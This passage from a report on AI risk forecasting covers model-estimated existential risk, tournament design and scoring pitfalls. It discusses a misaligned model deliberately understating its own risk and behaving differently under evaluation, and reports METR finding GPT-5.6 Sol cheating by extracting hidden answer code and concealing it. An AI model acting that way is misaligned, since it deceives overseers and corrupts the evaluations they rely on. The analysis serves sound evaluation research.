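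A good result would support that step under the conditions of the trial. It wouldn't show how many criminals would attempt the attack, and recruited volunteers may be less skilled or less determined than real attackers. Newer AI models could also quickly make the result outdated. Partial validation still deserves the most weight of these substitutes because it is the only one that compares an estimate with something that happened.

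### When AI systems judge AI systems

Using a language model to estimate risk raises another problem, which Jackson and colleagues call epistemic circularity. The model is built on the same kind of technology as the systems it assesses. Workshop participants raised this concern without data, and did not think it was a reason to exclude AI estimates altogether. The concern covers several ways an estimate could go wrong, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

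Shared training data is the best-supported explanation for why different models might agree. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may repeat the same published opinions. Jackson and colleagues cite research by Selby and others, who found that language models' estimates were biased towards subjects that are well represented in their training data. Novel kinds of attack are poorly represented there.

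Models may also make the same errors, whatever the cause. This would undermine the usual reason for averaging many forecasts. If n estimators are equally accurate and every pair has errors with correlation ρ, their average is only as good as that of

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimators. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to about two. Even with a correlation of 0.1, it is fewer than ten. These correlations are only illustrations. Measuring the real one for catastrophic risk would require knowing the right answers, and similar answers aren't enough to establish it, because accurate forecasters also agree with each other.

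A model might favour its own outputs, or judge its own developer's systems more leniently than a rival's. Anthropic has already published a review by Claude of its own misalignment assessment, so this bias could matter in practice. For risk estimates it is still a conjecture, but it would be easy to test. Researchers could give several models the same evidence about an AI system, change only the system's name, and see whether each model's estimate falls when the name is its own.

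The most serious possibility is that a misaligned model deliberately understates a risk so that people will deploy it or remove its safeguards. For risk estimates, this too is conjecture. Jackson and colleagues note that more capable systems may be better at recognising when someone is evaluating them, which would make distortion harder to catch. A good forecasting record would offer little protection, since the model could give honest forecasts about elections and interest rates and distort only its estimates of the risks it poses. Those estimates could also pass every consistency check if they were distorted in a consistent way.

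Using a different developer's model would help against favouritism and perhaps distortion, but not against shared training data. Asking human experts would help with all of these problems, though experts make errors of their own. An assessor who wants independent estimates therefore needs to know which problem she is trying to avoid.

### The 10% estimate of existential risk

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, November 2026) showed how closely language models can agree. Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The wording came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Kauk also asked for a 90% interval, the most likely cause and a short explanation. The models had no web access. Kauk ran each model five times at every available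 reasoning setting, for about $35 in total.

| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23 points |

The comparison exaggerates the difference a little, because each model's estimate is usually an average of five answers, while each researcher answered once. Based on how much the models' answers varied between runs, single answers would have a standard deviation of around 6 points, which is still only about a quarter of the researchers' standard deviation.

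Most models also gave the same cause. Loss of control over AI accounted for 88% of answers and competitive pressure for 10%. Models from Chinese developers gave slightly higher probabilities than American ones.

Kauk thinks the estimate is unlikely to be an independent judgement and plausibly reflects an average of what people have written, shaped by how developers trained the models to respond. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. That figure comes from a simple word search that didn't cover the models' hidden reasoning, so the share that relied on such sources could be higher.

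Other results fit this explanation. The models were released between May 2023 and November 2026. AI changed enormously in that time, but newer models' estimates weren't higher or lower overall. They did agree more closely, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 among later ones. Thinking for longer barely changed the estimates either, although it raised the upper end of the intervals. A forecaster working from evidence could have reached the same figure throughout this period, but that would be an unlikely coincidence.

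Models also disagree more on a less familiar question, which suggests that they may repeat well-known estimates where these exist. When Lorenz and Fritz asked two models about ransomware attacks, for which there was no well-known number, one model's figures implied nearly 19 times as many attacks as the other's. On existential risk, where people have published estimates for years, the middle 90% of 241 models differ by less than a factor of five.

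More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, and this is harder to explain as repetition. After adjusting for other differences, Kauk found that a typical estimate rose from 7% for models costing $0.03 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) to 13.2% for those costing $16. We can't tell from Kauk's data whether more capable models understand the danger better, perhaps because they have some knowledge of their own abilities, or whether they remember different sources or were trained differently.

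The result is slight evidence against the idea that models play down the dangers of AI. Their median estimate is twice the researchers', and the more capable models gave higher estimates. But the question was about AI in general, so a model could answer 10% and still understate the risk from itself.

Kauk suggests testing whether the figure persists when developers withhold published estimates from training. This would be the most direct test, but only a developer could easily run it. Others could change the question's wording or language, which Kauk also recommends, or give the models new evidence and check whether their estimates change. They could also ask for the risk by 2030, 2050 and 2100, since a model that gives 10% for all three dates is probably repeating a memorized number.

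Nobody can score the 10% estimate, because the question has no deadline and so can never resolve as no. If it resolved as yes, few people would be left to record it. Under reciprocal scoring, however, a model that answered 10% would score very well, because its answer would be very close to the median of the other 240 estimates.

On this evidence, the models' 10% mostly reflects expert opinion. It still has some value, and may even be more accurate than most individual experts' estimates, but it shouldn't count as a second opinion. A regulator who averaged it with the researchers' 5% would be counting much of the same human opinion twice.

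## What a tournament on frontier AI risk could test

Tournament organisers can score forecasts of how a new AI system will perform in a test, how much it will help novices in a trial, or whether its developer will declare it dangerous. Risk assessments depend on many judgements like these, although nobody can score a language model's 10% estimate of existential catastrophe. A useful contest would put the same technical questions to domain experts, superforecasters and AI systems.

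Nobody appears to have published such a contest. Jackson and colleagues noted in September 2026 that ForecastBench had not yet covered the technical questions most relevant to AI risk. They also left open whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much a model's abilities help with one step of a cyberattack.

Several projects come close to such a tournament. Parry and colleagues asked superforecasters and two kinds of expert to predict the result of a laboratory trial, but no AI system took part. The LEAP panel compares forecasts of AI progress by experts, superforecasters and the public. Metaculus has matched bots against professional forecasters, but on a broad mix of subjects. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI systems can hack and projects the trend, but not as a contest. RAND, a research organisation, ran a crowd forecasting programme on geopolitics, technology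 and policy in which 3,433 people made about 200,000 forecasts. The programme published 409 questions and scored 298, but it has ended and its website is now a read-only archive.

### What the questions could measure

AI systems' test scores are the easiest outcomes to collect. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which 421 people, mostly with some experience in AI, predicted the best scores these systems would reach by the end of 2025.

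| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks. It was furthest off on Cybench, which SaferAI uses in its risk models. Some respondents expected developers to avoid publishing high hacking scores, so they were partly forecasting what companies would disclose.

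Test results may also do little to settle disagreements about risk. Respondents who expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected this later. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a way to find more informative questions. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions whose answers would substantially change the participants' views on AI risk.

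Trials with people measure something closer to harm. In one trial, only 5.2% of novices with language models finished the core laboratory tasks. After Parry and colleagues' respondents learned this, their median prediction was 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. AI systems could enter their own predictions before anyone runs the trial again.

Developers' decisions about risk levels are also easy to score, at least in principle. Respondents to a survey described by Epoch AI forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' risks during 2025. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three, so the median forecasts have a mean Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three related questions can't show much about forecasting skill,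 but the 30% estimate came partly from respondents' doubts that models would give novices meaningful help.

### Predicting experiments

Questions about the results of unpublished experiments are good tests for AI systems because the models can't have read the answers. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models on such questions.

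They started with working programs for eight past data-science competitions, such as predicting New York taxi fares. Three AI models proposed changes to these programs, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it, then made the changes and trained the new versions. Of the 288 proposed changes, 269 were usable. The five models predicted each new score from the original program, its score and the proposed change to the code.

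The table measures changes in standard deviations of the results on the same task. The last column is calculated from Bansal and colleagues' figures.

| Model | Variance explained | Right direction | Average prediction when the real change was +1 | Average real change when the prediction was +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49% | 82% | 0.61 | 0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41% | 78% | 0.57 | 0.7 |
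| GPT-6 Astra | 38% | 76% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 18% | 72% | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 13% | 69% | 0.21 | 0.6 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates the size of large changes, because the predictions are smaller than the real changes. But any sensible forecaster who can't tell exactly which ideas will have large effects should make moderate predictions for all of them, so she will underestimate the large changes too. Someone who relies on a prediction needs to know how large the real change usually is after a prediction of that size. By that measure, all five models predicted changes that were too large. When Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of one standard deviation, for example, the real improvement averaged about 0.8.

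The predictions are good enough to help choose experiments. Under a simplifying assumption about how the results are distributed, picking the idea that Opus 5.5 predicted would do best, out of many, would achieve about 70% of the gain from picking the actual best. But accuracy varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5's predictions explained 94% of the variance on a task about detecting toxic comments and 39% on one about identifying dog breeds. For GPT-6 Astra, the figure ranged from 2% to 81% across tasks.

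Bansal and colleagues also checked whether the three models that had proposed ideas were too optimistic about their own. The average bias towards their own ideas was only 0.01 standard deviations (95% interval −0.06 to 0.08). This is mildly reassuring about using AI systems to judge AI systems. However, the prompt apparently didn't identify who had proposed each idea, so the study doesn't show how a model would respond if it were told that it was assessing itself.

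The study had no human forecasters. In another field, *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2025) reports that language models beat experts, and that a model given extra training on neuroscience papers did even better. Safety experiments may be harder to predict if fewer similar results have been published.

### Skill varies by subject

Accuracy seems to depend on the subject, even among ordinary news questions. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) tested four models on 25 questions in each of six categories, both without news extracts and with up to ten. The table shows Brier scores (lower is better) for GPT-5, the newest of the four.

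| Subject | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Politics | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Technology | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Entertainment | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Finance | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Sports | 0.28 | 0.23 |

GPT-5 did little better than a constant 50% forecast on technology, the category closest to AI risk. But 25 questions is a small sample, and the geopolitics questions may have been easier. Newer models with better search would probably do better in all six categories.

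News improved GPT-5's forecasts on five subjects but worsened Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on four. Karkar and Chopra describe one error that news caused, on a question about whether applications for MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. Without news, a model interpreted the question correctly and predicted yes, which was right. Given search results about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, it predicted no. A similar error could easily occur in a tournament on AI risk, because technical questions on the subject are full of terms like "High" and "uplift" that have both everyday and specialised meanings.

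AI progress may be unusually hard for both people and machines to forecast. Astral Codex Ten reports that top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved maths problems, by the end of the year.

Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't seem to solve the problem. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that the forecaster raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what fast progress would imply.

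### When the measurement depends on the rules

A question about a test result can fail because the evaluators can't settle on the result. METR (2026) tried to measthe time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

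| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a tournament had asked whether the time horizon would exceed 24 hours. The answer is no by METR's usual method and yes by the other two. A forecaster who said 90% would get a Brier score of 0.81 by the usual method and 0.01 by the others. Organisers could specify the usual method in advance, but its interval includes values above and below 24 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

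Benchmarks also change between the forecast and the result. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the time horizons of seven AI systems on two versions of METR's test. Each doubling of the horizon on the old version corresponded to an increase by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. A forecast based on the old version's trend could therefore miss even if the forecaster correctly predicted the models' improvement. Costa's sample is small and the preprint has a single author, but organisers can easily avoid this problem by naming the test version in the question.

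A tournament could also rely too heavily on one evaluator. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's collection, 52 came from METR's time horizon programme. Ten questions based on the same set of tasks would share its flaws, so they would provide much less evidence than ten questions based on separate tests.

Published results can change too. Epoch AI first gave the 2025 OSWorld result as 66.3%, then corrected it to 72.6%. The correction would have reversed the answer to a question about whether the score would reach 70%. Tournaments therefore need a date after which corrections no longer count.

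Forecasts of the trend can also become outdated quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task AI systems could complete doubled every eight months, or grew by a factor of 2.8 a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9 a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then surpassed that projection too. If a tournament took a year to set up, many of its questions might no longer be worth asking.

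### Decisions, unreported incidents and successful warnings

Developers control some of the outcomes that forecasters most want to predict. Another question in the 2025 survey was whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion from "medium" to "high". The median respondent gave this a 40% chance, but OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April and the question was never resolved. Organisers could keep the original definition and ask an independent panel to apply it, although the panel would need access to the developer's test results.

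A developer may also control what outside evaluators publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and that METR didn't change any conclusions in response. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR says the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A tournament that used such evaluations would need a contract that guaranteed publication.

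Incident counts have the opposite problem, because nobody controls them and many incidents never become public. Suppose that criminals use frontier AI systems in 40 serious attacks next year, but victims report only eight and investigators confirm AI's part in four. A tournament that counts confirmed cases would score a forecast of four as perfect and a forecast of 40 as ten times too high. If investigators then get better at detecting AI use, the count could double without any increase in attacks.

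Organisers can make a question answerable by asking about reports, but this changes what it measures. Better reporting would help more. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop pointed to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets airlines report problems to NASA, the US space agency, instead of directly to their regulator. They also suggested legal protection for developers and evaluators who disclose a danger before anyone has fixed it.

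A different problem is that a successful warning prevents the event that would have supported it. Organisers could ask for two forecasts of the risk, one if the developer leaves a weakness in place and one if the developer fixes it, then score only the forecast whose condition is met. Keeping forecasts secret until the questions resolve could also avoid the problem, but it would be irresponsible to hide a credible warning.

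A good test result can also be hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment. If future models show much less of this behaviour, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to evade detection. A forecaster who correctly predicts fewer recorded cases of concealment therefore hasn't necessarily predicted a safer model.

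### Conditional questions

Risk assessments usually concern a plan, such as releasing a model with certain safeguards. The matching forecast is conditional, giving the probability of harm if the developer carries out that plan. If the developer does something else, the organisers cancel the question without scoring it.

Most of a tournament's conditional questions can end up cancelled. Suppose organisers ask about four possible release plans for each of 50 models. Developers choose one plan per model, so 150 of the 200 questions are cancelled. If 2% of releases are followed by a serious incident, only about one of the remaining 50 questions will involve an incident.

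Forecasts that depend on surprising results are even less likely to be scored. Parry and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a repeat of the laboratory trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with language models and only 5% without them. The median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak then rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half the novices succeeded, it was 1.3%. But the middle half of respondents' predictions for a 2026 repeat ran from 6% to 7.5%, so most of them didn't expect either result.

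Even a conditional forecast that resolves may not show a safeguard's effect. Suppose half of all models are dangerous and the rest are ordinary, and developers put strong safeguards on 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the ordinary ones.

| | Risk without strong safeguards | Risk with strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 10% | 4% |
| Ordinary models | 1% | 0.4% |
| All models that developers release this way | 1.9% | 3.6% |

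The safeguards cut the risk by 60% for both kinds of model, yet incidents are almost twice as common among models that have them. A forecaster who gives a 3.6% chance of an incident for a model with strong safeguards and 1.9% for one without is perfectly accurate, but anyone who reads the difference as the effect of the safeguards will wrongly conclude that they increase the risk.

One solution is to include more details in the condition, such as the model's test results and who can use it. Astral Codex Ten points out that ten yes/no details produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for people but manageable for an AI system. At least one company tries something similar, but no studies have measured how well it works. The method fails if the condition leaves out a detail that matters.

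The other solution is to make both conditions happen. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it again to observe the decision's effect directly. The real world is harder to predict than a game, but the experiment may show whether AI systems are worse at causal questions than at ordinary ones. On AI risk, an evaluator could test the same model with and without a safeguard, so neither question would need to be cancelled.

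The limited evidence suggests that AI systems handle conditional questions poorly. According to Astral Codex Ten, the institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, and didn't seem to fully understand what a condition was. In late 2026, the researchers thought that AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and were preparing a new benchmark. Until its results are out, a developer can't assume that an AI system's good record on ordinary questions applies to forecasts of the form "if we release this model with these safeguards".

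### An illustrative contest with four groups

One illustrative design compares experts working alone, experts with AI help, superforecasters, and AI systems working alone. The organisers recruit 40 experts and randomly assign 20 to each expert group, so that the two groups are likely to be similar. They also recruit 20 superforecasters and collect 20 forecasts per question from AI systems built by at least three developers. None of these systems is the model under test.

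Every forecaster, human or AI, gets the same file on each question, with the model's earlier test results, a description of the safeguards and the rules for settling the answer. Nobody can search the web. This makes the comparison a test of judgement, but it removes an advantage that AI systems would have in practice. The organisers could run the AI systems again with web access and report those results separately.

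All participants submit sealed first estimates. The experts with AI help then see the AI group's median and reasons, and submit a second estimate.

Ten sample questions could look like this. "Model X" is a new frontier system that the organisers have permission to test before its release.

| | Question | Kind of outcome | How the organisers settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What share of 50 private hacking tasks will Model X solve? | Test result | An outside evaluator counts cheating as failure |
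| 2 | What share will it solve with ten times the computing budget? | Test result | The same evaluator repeats the test |
| 3 | Will Model X hide a planted error from its user in over 5% of 200 runs? | Test result | Two reviewers read each run, and a third settles disagreements |
| 4 | By how much will a new filter reduce successful jailbreaks? | Unpublished experiment | Testers make the same attempts with and without the filter |
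| 5 | Will extra training on harmless data make Model X refuse at least 10% fewer harmful requests? | Unpublished experiment | Testers use a fixed set of requests |
| 6 | What share of novices will finish a simulated attack with Model X's help? | Trial | Researchers randomly assign 400 volunteers to have its help or not |
| 7 | How much higher will that share be than among novices without it? | Trial | The same trial |
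| 8 | How many attacks involving frontier AI will a named database list next year? | Reported incidents | The count on a fixed date, requiring two sources for AI's role |
| 9 | Will the developer place Model X in its highest cyber risk tier? | Developer's decision | A panel applies the original definition if the developer changes it |
| 10 | If the developer releases Model X with the filter, will outsiders publish a way round it within 30 days? | Conditional | Testers confirm that the method works. No release with the filter, no score |

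Some of these questions have a quantity as their answer. The organisers can turn each into three yes/no questions and average the Brier scores. For question 1, they could ask whether Model X will solve more than 20%, 40% and 60% of the tasks. If a forecaster gives these probabilities of 90%, 60% and 20%, and Model X solves 45% of the tasks, her score is (0.01 + 0.16 + 0.04)/3 = 0.07.

The organisers compare the groups' median forecasts on each question, then average the differences separately for each kind of outcome. They also enter a simple rule that extends past trends or repeats past frequencies. Ten questions are too few to rank the groups reliably, so a real contest would need hundreds, spread over many models and evaluators. It would also need to count each pair of closely related questions, such as 1 and 2 or 6 and 7, as little more than one question.

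The organisers should say in advance what each result would mean.

| Result | Claim it would support |
|---|---|
| AI systems do best on test results but worst on trials | Use AI to estimate what a model can do, and people to estimate how much it helps attackers |
| Superforecasters beat experts who had the same file | Choose human assessors by their forecasting record |
| Experts with AI beat both experts alone and AI alone | Pay experts to review AI estimates |
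| AI alone beats experts with AI | Don't let experts override the AI's numbers on this kind of question |
| An average of the AI's estimates and the experts' sealed ones beats the experts' revised ones | Collect the two separately and combine them afterwards |
| The simple rule beats every group | Use the rule, since nobody's judgement improves on it |

A tie between AI systems and experts would need more careful interpretation. Suppose the organisers decide beforehand that a gap of 0.02 in the mean Brier score is too small to matter. If the AI systems score 0.005 worse, with a 95% interval from 0.01 better to 0.018 worse, the organisers can reasonably say that AI estimates are good enough to replace experts' on those questions. If the interval runs from 0.05 better to 0.06 worse, the contest was too small to show whether the AI systems are as good as the experts, and a developer shouldn't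 advertise the result as proof that its model is.
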